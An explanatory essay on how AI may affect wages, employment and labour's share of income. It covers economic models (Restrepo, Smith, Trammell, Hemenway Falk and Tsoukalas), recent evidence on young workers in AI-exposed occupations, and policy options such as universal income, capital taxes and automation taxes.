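Restrepo describes two ways an economy could reach the point where AI can do all work. In one, AI could already do a job, but there isn't enough compute to make it worthwhile. In the other, compute is plentiful, and firms are waiting for someone to work out how AI can do the job.

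Suppose translators work on manuals, contracts and court interpreting, and AI needs the least compute for manuals and the most for interpreting. If compute is scarce, AI takes over manuals first. Translators gradually move to contracts and interpreting, and their pay falls as compute becomes less valuable. Their pay can recover before AI starts on the next task. Total wages across the economy rise throughout.

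If compute is plentiful, firms switch to AI as soon as it can do a task. When AI learns to handle contracts, all the translators who worked on them have to look for other work at the same time. Their pay can suddenly rise or fall, and it falls if the AI saves too little. People whose work AI still can't do may earn a large premium, but that premium disappears when AI learns the translators' last task. If court interpreters earn $40 an hour and AI can do the same work with $6 of compute, nobody will pay them more than $6 an hour.

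Today's AI is somewhere between the two cases. New abilities are often expensive at first, which gives people some warning. But if the cost falls tenfold a year, AI that needs $60 of compute for an hour of interpreting becomes cheaper than an interpreter who charges $40 an hour in about two months, and costs $6 after a year. Even if pay falls smoothly, it could fall much faster than most people can retrain.

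### Which workers lose

The simple task model has only one kind of worker, so a displaced translator immediately earns the same as everyone else. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into three groups. As AI improves and firms switch to it, wages change differently in each:

- People who can build AI, such as machine-learning engineers, see their pay rise faster than GDP.
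- People whom AI neither replaces nor needs for its own production, such as doctors and teachers, see their pay rise in line with GDP.
- People whom AI can replace, such as translators and routine programmers, see their pay fall even though total output is growing.

The third group's pay falls because it can't exceed the price of AI that does the same work. The pay gap between the first and third groups depends only on how productive AI production is, not on how many people are in each group. For example, if the first group's wages make up half the cost of producing AI, doubling the productivity of AI production quadruples the gap. Having fewer translators would therefore not protect their pay, because firms would use more AI instead.

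Retraining can still help the person who retrains, because it moves them into a better-paid group. But the model suggests that some people will need financial support. A tax on AI builders could keep replaceable workers at their old standard of living. The tax rate needed would first rise as those workers' pay falls, then decline once the builders are so much richer that a smaller fraction of their pay is enough.

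### New tasks and changing jobs

Automation can also create new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the effect of these tasks on labour the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises labour demand and the labour share. In the example with 100 tasks, machines do 41 after the automation. If a new task that only people can do replaces one of those 41, labour's share goes back to 60%.

Some new tasks have already appeared. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered eleven occupations where chatbots can do some of the work, including accountancy, journalism, programming and teaching. Among chatbot users whose employers promoted chatbots, about 17% had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with 8% of users whose employers did not. These tasks included checking AI's output,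 drafting content and writing rules for AI use. Some of this work may be temporary, since AI could later check its own output. A worker with a new task may also spend very little time on it.

The few chatbot users who changed occupation tended to move into better-paid ones, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. People who change jobs may already be more ambitious, so this doesn't show that AI caused the gain. But many of these users moved into IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications, so AI may be making it easier to enter a new occupation without years of retraining.

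AI can also raise the pay of people who stay in their job, at least at first. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review from the International Center for Law & Economics, which is sceptical of new AI regulation, describes an experiment by Ali Merali with 300 professional translators. Using a model trained with ten times as much compute raised their earnings per minute by 16%, and the less skilled translators gained about four times as much as the more skilled. But a short experiment can't show what happens to translators' rates once everyone has the same tool, and experts' skill is worth less if beginners can do almost as well.

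### Young Americans in exposed jobs

Economists call an occupation exposed if AI could do or help with much of its work. So far, they have found little sign of mass job losses in exposed occupations. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the effects on jobs are small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers. They did most of their analysis in June and expect that most of the transition is still to come.

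*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about young people. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 11%, while the number in other occupations rose by 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by 6%.

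Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were largest in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. There were none where people mainly use it to help with their own work, and among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher where such use was more common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people learn from courses and textbooks but worse at what they learn from experience. That would explain why older workers have been safer so far, though they would have less time to benefit from retraining if they lost their jobs.

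The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations falls from 18 to 9 percentage points after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, could therefore explain part of the gap. But AI may affect graduates because it can do what they learned at university, in which case the adjustment would remove some of AI's real effect.

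The 19% figure probably also overstates what happened across the country. In a large national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths grew by about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, and the true change could have been zero, compared with 13 points at the ADP firms. The results from the two sources are very similar for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was over 20 points in both. They differ mostly for education, health and public administration. The fall in young office workers' jobs at these firms is therefore more convincing than the size of the effect for young people in general.

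Government records also show a decline in young people's jobs. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within each American state. In the fifth of these industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

### Whether AI is the cause

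Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have been using it for much. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found in unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before the release. *What is really happening to jobs?* (SIEPR, 2026), a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, lists other possible causes. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates quickly in March 2022, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work made it harder for new staff to learn from colleagues.

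These could explain why the decline began, but they explain less convincingly why it continued. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed occupations had already lost their pandemic gains by November 2022, and young people's employment in them kept falling behind for more than three years, even after interest rates had peaked. Allowing for exposure to interest rates or for remote work made little difference. SIEPR also notes that, in a version of the payroll study with more controls, the decline was not noticeable until 2024, when AI was better and more firms were using it. AI is therefore more likely to be part of the cause after 2024 than before, though these comparisons can't show how much of the decline it caused.

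Unemployment figures are less consistent. SIEPR reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people there take longer to find new jobs. The choice of exposure measure may explain some of the difference. SIEPR's measure dates from 2021, before chatbots were common, and Brookings warns that the available measures do not entirely agree.

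AI exposure also can't explain most of the recent difficulty in finding work. The Richmond Fed calculates that people from highly exposed occupations account for at most a third of the fall in the rate at which unemployed Americans find jobs, while people from less exposed occupations account for about half.

Studies of new graduates seem to conflict too. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau paper, finds that graduates in the most exposed subjects are 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and that they earn 13% less. But in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change this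 result.

Both could be right. Fairlie and Wu studied graduates in general, so their results could miss a loss that affects only a few subjects. Unemployment figures also count a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop as employed. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates taking work in lower-paying sectors.

### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't should help separate AI's effects from those of other causes. Humlum and Vestergaard did this by linking their survey to official Danish records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Earnings and hours changed no differently for chatbot users than for similar workers who didn't use chatbots, and the estimates ruled out average effects above 2% in either direction. This was true even for workers who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time.

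Employment of young people in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is some of the best evidence that something other than AI caused the early decline. It isn't decisive, because AI can also affect firms that don't use it. If an agency that uses AI wins customers from one that doesn't, the second agency may stop hiring. If AI lowers the going rate for translation, it lowers pay at both agencies. The comparison also ends before many firms had AI agents that could complete long jobs without help.

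According to SIEPR, one study found that employment at American firms grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI. But growing firms may be more willing to adopt AI, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

### Why pay has changed less than hiring

The models mostly predict that the pay of replaceable workers will fall, but payroll records show hardly any sign of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in basic salaries between more and less exposed occupations, and no clear relationship between exposure and young people's starting pay. Their data leave out bonuses, commission and company shares, which are often a large part of pay in exposed jobs.

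One likely reason is that employers rarely cut salaries. If an AI can do half of a junior analyst's work, a firm may keep its current analysts on the same pay and not hire another. The person it would have hired might take a worse-paid job in another industry. That loss isn't counted in the average salary of analysts, but it appears when the Census Bureau follows graduates from university into whatever work they find.

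AI might also raise pay for some exposed jobs and lower it for others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a theory by David Autor and Neil Thompson that the effect depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI does an accountant's data entry, the remaining work needs more expertise and may pay better, though there may be fewer jobs. If AI takes over the difficult judgements, more people can do the remaining work, so pay may fall.

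Pay has already fallen in some places. A review by the International Center for Law & Economics describes a British study by Bouke Klein Teeselink, in which firms exposed to AI cut junior jobs and advertised lower salaries for exposed occupations. The review also includes an American study that found small positive effects on wages. Most such studies compare one group of workers with another, so they can't show whether AI has raised or lowered the average real wage. They also provide little evidence about self-employed translators, designers and programmers, who don't appear on a payroll and have no salary to protect them when their rates fall.

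## The labour share and who owns the machines

National accounts, unlike payroll studies, show what share of a country's income goes to all its workers together. That share can fall while their pay rises. Suppose an economy's output doubles from 100 to 200 and labour's share falls from 60% to 40%. Labour income rises from 60 to 80, so if the number of workers stays the same, their average pay rises by a third. The owners of machines, land and other assets gain far more, as their income triples from 40 to 120. Labour's share would have to fall to 30% to cancel out the workers' gain.

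### How readily AI replaces people

More AI may lower only labour's share of income or lower wages as well, depending largely on the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. In the example below, the owners of ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles, always receive a third of income. Workers and the owners of AI share the other two-thirds. AI owners start with a fifth of that, leaving workers with 53% of all income. The amount of AI then grows tenfold, while the number of workers and the amount of ordinary capital stay the same.

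| Elasticity between AI and labour | Output | Real wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +14% | +39% | 65% |
| 2 | +61% | +13% | 37% |
| 5 | +83% | −11% | 26% |
| Perfect substitutes | +99% | −29% | 19% |

As AI becomes more plentiful, labour's share of income falls if the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour is above 1, but wages fall only if it is above 3. More AI helps workers by doing tasks that complement theirs, but it also hurts them by using some of the same buildings and vehicles, which leaves less for each worker. The second effect is larger when AI and people do nearly the same things. The wage threshold is 3 here because ordinary capital receives a third of income. Berg and colleagues' robot model has a similar threshold.

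If AI has caused labour's share to fall, the elasticity of substitution is probably above 1. It could be 2, in which case wages would rise, or 5, in which case they would fall.

### What American workers receive now

Two official measures of the American labour share are at record lows. The Commerce Department's measure divides employees' pay and benefits by all the income from production in the country. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that it was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. This year is on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929.

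The other measure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which gives 53.0% for the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP, and leaves out government, non-profit organisations and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. It also counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay.

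| | Commerce Department | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Whole economy | Businesses outside farming |
| Self-employed people's work | Not counted as pay | Partly counted as pay |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% | 53.0% |
| Lowest since | 1929 | 1947 |

Mixing the two measures exaggerates the decline. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that the share was between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, but that range is comparable with the 53.0%, not the 49.6%. Some articles give 52.8% for the second quarter, which the Bureau published before revising its data in the autumn. The Bureau will revise the third-quarter figure on 8 December.

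Real hourly pay for American workers rose 1.0% over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose 2.1%. Workers are therefore earning slightly more but receiving a smaller share of output, as in the economy where output doubles, though on a much smaller scale. Pay did not rise steadily, and in the second quarter it fell at an annual rate of 1.9%.

The American economy produces about $33 trillion a year, so one percentage point of national income is roughly $330 billion, or about $2,000 for each of some 160 million workers. If labour's share of business output were still 60% and output were the same, pay in the business sector would be about 13% higher.

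### Why the share has fallen

Much of the decline in the labour share happened before generative AI existed. *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, a 2026 paper by Garga and Olivei of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes nearly five decades of relative stability followed by a sharp fall from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. The share then held fairly steady for a decade after the 2008 financial crisis and has been falling again since the pandemic. GDN Online attributes the longer decline partly to weaker unions and partly to companies moving well-paid factory jobs abroad.

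AI could have contributed only to the latest fall in the labour share. Garga and Olivei found that this fall was spread across many industries and appeared under different measures of the share. They tested two explanations, new technology and companies' growing power over prices. Technology seems to have played some part, while the evidence that market power grew by itself is weaker. The two are hard to separate because technology can also give a company more market power. "Technology" here includes every kind of automation, so their result doesn't show how much AI contributed.

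Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks AI has contributed little to recent productivity gains so far (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). He attributes them mostly to a decade of older automation, capital spending and slower hiring by companies that took on too many people after the pandemic. Companies kept most of those gains as profit. Daco expects AI to concentrate profits further, at least at first, and sees no reason why labour's share should stop falling at 50%. In the 1990s, a few technology companies also gained first, but cheaper software then made other firms more productive and wages rose. Daco doubts that AI's benefits will necessarily spread as quickly.

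Highfill and Samuels found that labour's share fell faster in AI-intensive industries. This is consistent with a small early effect from AI, but it isn't enough to establish the cause.

### Pay when AI can do all work

The recent decline is small compared with what Restrepo's model predicts for a world where AI can do all economically valuable work. Labour's share there tends to zero, even with perfect competition and even though people still have jobs. The argument has four steps:

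1. A task gets done by people, by compute or by both. Each task needs a certain amount of compute to match an hour of a person's work.
2. Once firms use compute for every task, an hour of a person's work frees the compute that would have done it. A firm can use that compute elsewhere.
3. People are therefore equivalent to extra compute. Total output depends on the machines' compute plus the compute that people save.
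4. With constant returns, each unit of that total adds the same amount to output, however many units there are.

Pay then follows a simple rule:

> wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replace an hour of the person's work

Suppose a unit of compute produces $2 worth of goods and an AI needs 10 units to do an hour of a translator's work. The translator earns $20 an hour. No firm would pay more, because the AI costs $20. If translators earned only $15, firms would hire them and use the freed compute to produce $20 worth of something else. Competition between firms would then bring the wage back to $20. People who can do several tasks choose the one that would take an AI the most compute.

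Restrepo allows for some work that firms never automate. He calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests that hospitality, design and the arts might be examples. Food, energy and logistics are more likely to be bottlenecks, so AI ends up doing at least some of that work. Supplementary jobs could look much as they do today, but their pay could not keep rising with the economy. Restaurants would automate a waiter's job once the waiter cost more than the compute needed to do it.

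#### Why better AI need not raise wages

Suppose researchers find a way to halve the compute that every task needs. Each unit of compute then produces $4 worth of goods instead of $2. But replacing the translator now takes 5 units instead of 10, and 5 × $4 is still $20, so the real wage doesn't change.

If this economy has 400 units of compute and 10 hours of human work, output rises from $1,000 to $1,800 while total wages stay at $200. Labour's share falls from 20% to 11%.

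An improvement in only one task has a very different effect. Suppose translation makes up 1% of the economy and is the only task that comes to need half as much compute as before. A unit of compute is then worth hardly more than it was, so the pay of translators who can do nothing else falls from $20 to about $10. If instead every task except nursing needs half as much compute as before, nurses who started on $20 earn almost $40. Under the formula, people therefore gain when AI improves more slowly at their work than at everything else.

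Wages can also rise if discoveries make all work more valuable, whether people or machines do it. A better crop variety, for example, raises the harvest from an hour of farming by either a person or a robot. In Restrepo's version of the model with scientific research, AI speeds up such discoveries. If compute grows 10% a year, and new ideas become harder to find at a rate that limits technological progress to 5%, wages grow 5% a year and output grows 15%. Wages would double in about fourteen years, but workers' share of income would fall to about a quarter of its starting level.

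#### How small the share could become

Restrepo gives a ceiling for labour's share:

> labour's share ≤ human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute is the computing capacity needed to replace everyone. As a rough guide, he estimates each person's brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and cites a 2023 estimate of 10^21 for all the world's computers. At the lower figure, eight billion brains have 8,000 times the capacity of those computers. The world's compute would need to double about 13 times to match them, or 23 times at the higher figure. The ceiling would then be 50%, and three more doublings would lower it to 11%. It would fall sooner if AI needs less compute than a brain to do the same work.

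Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can keep growing like this, because chip makers are approaching the physical limits of miniaturisation. They also cite research on computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The cost of a fixed level of AI ability has recently been falling faster than that on most measures, so automating these tasks may become economic sooner. But the model describes only where the economy ends up, without a timeline for getting there.

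Total wages should still be no lower than before AI, as long as land and energy don't run short, because, as Restrepo argues, people could otherwise keep working without AI.

### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful, arguing in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better than they are at everything. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people and countries gain by doing what they are relatively best at and trading for the rest. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from investing.

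In Smith's main example, a unit of compute can provide $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour. A human doctor provides $200 worth of care in the same time. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it for medicine produces $1,000 less than using it for engineering. It makes more sense to let the AI do the engineering and pay a person to see the patient.

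This argument explains why people would still have work, but it doesn't show that their pay would keep rising. If patients became richer and the value of the doctor's hour rose from $200 to $400, the AI's care would be worth $2,000, as much as its engineering. If the doctor charged more than $400, clinics would rent the compute instead. The doctor's pay therefore can't exceed $400, a fifth of the value of a unit of compute, as in Restrepo's formula. If the AI became ten times as good as the doctor instead of five, the limit would fall to $200.

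Restrepo also objects to the idea that AI would leave whole kinds of work to people. If AI did only engineering, the amount of engineering would keep growing while the amount of medical care stayed fixed. More engineering would soon be worth little without more care to go with it, so firms would use some of their compute to provide medical care. Ricardo's theory of trade doesn't require both sides to specialise. AI here is like a very large country trading with a small one. The large country often makes both goods, and its costs set the prices at which the small country can sell.

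Smith disagrees with people who expect compute to become extremely cheap. He argues that a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it, so it will always cost too much to use for everything. Restrepo agrees that compute always has a cost, but in his basic model its value settles at a fixed level instead of rising forever. Once AI can do every task, doubling compute doubles output, and each unit adds as much as before. For wages to keep growing as Smith hopes, the economy needs not just more compute but discoveries that raise the value of human work too.

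Smith says good jobs are possible but not certain. Comparative advantage protects people only if something specific to AI, such as a shortage of chips, limits its supply. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but they needed city land and people's time, which had become more valuable for other purposes. If owners could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up energy prices until people couldn't afford fuel or even food. Smith thinks this is unlikely, partly because chip factories are so expensive, but he supports laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

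### Whether buyers will keep paying for people

Restrepo's result depends on the assumption that enough compute can replace any kind of work. Thompson and colleagues point out that this may not be true of sport, because spectators want to see people struggle and win. Restrepo replies that an AI therapist could be so much better than a human one that few patients would insist on the human. That seems plausible for therapy, where the patient wants to get well, but less plausible for football.

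The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that demand for human services could become large. As AI makes standard products cheap, people have more money to spend on things whose value depends partly on who provides them, such as care, teaching, hospitality and craftwork. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who found that rising incomes explain over three-quarters of the historical shift in spending from farming to manufacturing to services, and that changes in relative prices explain the rest.

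He also describes an experiment in which people bid more for an art print when they knew it was the only copy. The increase was 44% for human-made work and only 21% for work made with AI. The businesses he has in mind, including education and care, already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But most of their customers have had no machine that could do the same job, so those jobs don't show how many people would pay extra for a human. The experiment tests this more directly, though only for one kind of product.

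Philip Trammell doubts that such preferences will hold up labour's share. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which he wrote, first gives the best case for the other side, using a formula for how much satisfaction people get from machine-made goods (M) and human services (H):

> satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−M)) + (1 − e^(−H))

In this example, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. The quantity of human services (H) stays at 1 because the number of people is limited, while the quantity of machine-made goods (M) grows. People spend 9% of their money on human services when M is 1, 52% when it is 5, and 99% when it is 10. By then they have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them. Even a mild liking for human services could therefore push labour's share close to 100%.

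Trammell then gives several reasons why this probably won't happen:

- Other things are scarce too. Natural beaches, historical objects and patented products could absorb the extra spending instead.
- Rivals may never have enough of some machine-made services. An army or a company in a lawsuit wants more than its opponent has, however much that is.
- Human services take time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi wouldn't choose one with a driver even if it were free.
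- Companies keep inventing new things to buy, so people don't run out of machine-made goods they want.

The last reason has the most historical support. People have invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones, and the whole American arts, entertainment and recreation industry is now just 1.1% of GDP. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might instead have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and cheese and spend the rest of their money on singers. Trammell also cites Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their money on things that take a lot of labour to produce. Labour's share has still fallen as the country has become richer, because new technology created new uses for capital.

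Imas replies that industrial goods displaced craftwork when most people were too poor to pay extra for it, so history may be a bad guide to a very rich society. He points to today's billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and art. Trammell answers that a medieval lord's spending would have been a bad guide to how an ordinary American spends a similar income today, because there are so many new things to buy.

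Imas and Trammell disagree less than it seems. Imas accepts that labour's share may shrink and claims only that it will remain substantial. Trammell expects a preference for human services to slow the fall, and takes no position on whether wages will rise. Trammell's case seems stronger for labour's share in the very long run, while Imas's is more useful for predicting where people will work over the next few decades. Even a high labour share might not help most workers if a few famous performers received much of it.

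### Who owns the machines

As labour's share falls, a household's income depends more on what it owns, and ownership is very uneven. About 58% of American families owned shares in 2022, including through funds and retirement accounts, but most of them owned little, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances. In 2025, the richest tenth of households owned about 87% of shares held directly or through mutual funds, while the poorer half owned about 1%, according to the Federal Reserve's household wealth accounts. Garga and Olivei note that wages are spread much more evenly than capital, so a shift of income from labour to capital can widen inequality.

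Suppose 100 households earn equal pay, and the richest ten receive 87% of capital income. If output doubles and labour's share falls from 60% to 40%, average household income rises from $100 to $200. The average for the richest ten rises from $408 to $1,124, a gain of 175%. The average for the other 90 rises from about $66 to $97, a gain of 48%. A household that owns no capital gains 33%. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because homes and pensions are also capital and more people own them.

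More competition would help by removing the extra profit that a dominant company makes. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects the benefits to spread widely if AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", and to go mostly to investors if a few companies dominate, Reuters reports. But owners of compute would still earn a normal return even with competition, and in Restrepo's model that return makes up nearly all income, although no company has any market power.

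### Ways to share the income

Restrepo mentions two ways to spread this income: a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing what it earns. Smith mentions taxing the owners of AI. These proposals can be combined, since taxes or public ownership could fund a universal income.

A universal income of $1,000 a month for about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly 10% of GDP. Everyone would get it without having to prove that they had lost their job to AI. But the source of the money matters more as labour's share of income falls. A tax on pay alone would have to take about a fifth of all pay today. If labour's share fell to 20%, the tax would have to take half of all pay, mostly from the people the payment was meant to help.

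#### Taxes on capital

By contrast, a tax on capital income has the advantage that the income it applies to grows as labour's share falls, but it may lead owners to invest less. In the earlier example where new machines raised the hourly wage to $30, each hour of work used $700 of capital, and interest and wear together cost 10% of that capital a year. Suppose interest makes up half of that cost and the government taxes the interest at 20%.

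If owners keep investing as before, the tax raises $7 per hour of work and the wage stays at $30. If they insist on earning 5% after tax, the interest rate before tax has to rise to 6.25%. The tax then raises $8.75, but the wage also falls by $8.75, to $21.25, so workers would be no better off even if they received all of the revenue.

How much owners would cut back is unsettled, and Caselli and Manning disagree with Moll and colleagues on the same question about savers. A government can partly avoid the problem by taxing income that doesn't depend on new investment, such as land rents or the extra profits of dominant companies. But it may find those profits hard to tell apart from the reward for taking a risk on new technology.

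#### Public ownership of compute

A government could also own compute, or shares in the companies that do, and pay the returns to everyone. This would not raise taxes on private investment, but the government would first have to buy the assets. To pay $1,000 a month to every American adult from a 5% return, a public fund would need about $65 trillion, nearly two years of GDP. If the government borrowed the money, it could pay out only what remained of the return after interest.

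Compute also differs from land or oil because chips wear out or become obsolete within years. A government that owned data centres would have to keep replacing chips and deciding what to build, and private companies might do both better. A fund that owned shares in many companies would avoid most of those decisions. It would suit a country with no large AI companies of its own, which can't easily tax the owners of foreign AI companies but can buy shares in them.

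Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so a fund that buys shares before AI profits become obvious gets much more for its money, but it also risks losing money if the profits never arrive. A government can collect taxes without predicting which companies will succeed, but only if it keeps enough power over the owners of AI.

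## Whether lost wages reduce demand for what machines make

Workers spend most of what they earn, while rich owners save much of their income, so total spending can fall when income moves from workers to owners. Some people conclude that automation will be self-defeating, because the workers firms lay off are also customers.

### Two popular versions

In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026), Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, argues that AI companies are worth little without customers, and that people can't be customers if AI has taken their income. He doubts that a shorter working week would help, because employers would pay four days' wages for four days' work. He would share the gains through taxes or a public fund that owns half of all AI shares.

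The investment research firm CitriniResearch (2026) describes *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* as "a scenario, not a prediction". It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment is 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their peak. Firms have replaced office workers with AI, and those workers spend less. Companies that sold to them then cut costs by buying more AI, which puts more people out of work. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and others like her push down drivers' pay. The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that counts in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households.

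### Why firms might automate too much

If firms can see that layoffs will cost them customers, they might be expected to stop. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas explain why they might not. In their model, N identical firms sell the same product, and either a person or an AI can do each job equally well. The other variables are:

- w is a worker's pay, c is the cost of the AI, and s = w − c is what a firm saves by automating a job.
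- λ is the fraction of their income that workers spend on the firms' product.
- η is the fraction of lost pay that dismissed workers get back through new jobs or benefits.
- ℓ = λ(1 − η)w is the spending that the firms lose, between them, for each automated job.
- k measures how quickly jobs become harder to hand over to AI. Automating one more job costs k multiplied by the share of jobs already automated.

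A firm keeps the whole saving when it automates a job. But the firms share customers' spending equally, so it bears only ℓ ÷ N of the lost spending, and its rivals bear the rest. This gives two different answers for how much to automate:

> share of jobs a firm automates when it decides alone = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k
>
> share that gives all firms together the most profit = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Suppose there are seven firms, a worker costs $100 and an AI costs $30, so s is $70. A replaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay and is left $70 short. Workers spend half their income on the product, so ℓ is $35, of which each firm bears only $5. If k is $100, a firm deciding alone automates 65% of its jobs, but all seven would do best together by automating 35%.

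To calculate prices and profits, suppose also that each job produces one unit of the product and that other buyers spend a fixed $60 for every job that existed at the start. All figures below are per original job.

| | No automation | 35% automated | 65% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $110.00 | $97.75 | $87.25 |
| Cost | $100.00 | $81.63 | $75.63 |
| Profit | $10.00 | $16.13 | $11.63 |
| Workers' income | $100.00 | $75.50 | $54.50 |

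Both workers and owners would be better off if firms stopped at automating 35% of their jobs. But a firm that broke an agreement to do so and automated 65% would gain $4.50 per job, while its six rivals would lose $9 between them. Each firm has this incentive whatever the others do, and it grows stronger with more competitors. With a very large number of firms, each automates 70% of its jobs and AI adds nothing to profits.

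The table also shows that firms still sell everything they make. Output is the same in all three columns, and the price falls until people buy it all. The other buyers get 26% more for their $60 at 65% automation than with none, a gain that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out when they add up profits and workers' income. But even with lower prices, workers as a group are about 20% poorer at 35% automation and 39% poorer at 65%, if the other things they buy cost the same as before.

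Like the optimistic argument, the trap therefore depends on what happens to dismissed workers. If they recover all their lost pay (η = 1), the two answers are the same. If they move into better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think η is usually below 1, because workers who lost jobs in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

Near-free AI rules out one of the model's worst outcomes, in which every firm ends up worse off than it was without AI. If handing jobs over to AI costs nothing, this happens only when the saving on a job is smaller than the spending lost. In the example, that would require the AI to cost more than $65. An AI that costs almost nothing saves the firm nearly the whole wage, and workers can't cut their spending by more than the pay they lose.

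### Which policies work in the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies and find that only a tax on automation closes the gap completely. In the example, the tax would be $30 per automated job, equal to the part of the lost spending that falls on rivals. A firm deciding alone would then stop automating at 35%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the harm from each layoff and allow a lower tax later.

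The other policies do less:

- A universal basic income raises a firm's revenue by the same amount however many jobs it automates, so it still chooses 65%.
- A tax on profits doesn't change the choice either. A firm that keeps 80% of its profit still makes the most at 65%.
- Giving workers a share of profits helps a little. Even if they received all the profits, firms would still automate 61% of jobs.
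- Retraining works mostly by making automation less harmful. If workers recovered 80% of lost pay instead of 30%, firms would automate 69% of jobs and the best joint choice would be 60%.
- Voluntary agreements between firms fail because each firm gains by breaking them.

This is a narrow test, since a basic income would still help people who lost their jobs. The automation tax also has drawbacks. It could push automation abroad, and in the example it keeps the price at $97.75 instead of $87.25. If displaced workers soon found equally good jobs, buyers would pay more for no benefit. The case for the tax therefore depends on how well the government can estimate η, which nobody yet knows for AI.

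### Where the missing wages go

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied to the Citrini scenario within days. Its *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) argues that owners can spend their profits, invest them or pay them out, and that governments can tax them. Lower prices also leave customers with more to spend. Demand would fall permanently only if owners ran out of things to invest in and governments failed to redistribute the income.

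The Citrini scenario itself includes a company that cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. Half of the $30 million saved on wages goes to AI suppliers, who need chips, electricity and buildings. The other half becomes profit or lower prices. Demand falls only to the extent that the people who receive this money neither spend it nor fund somebody else's spending.

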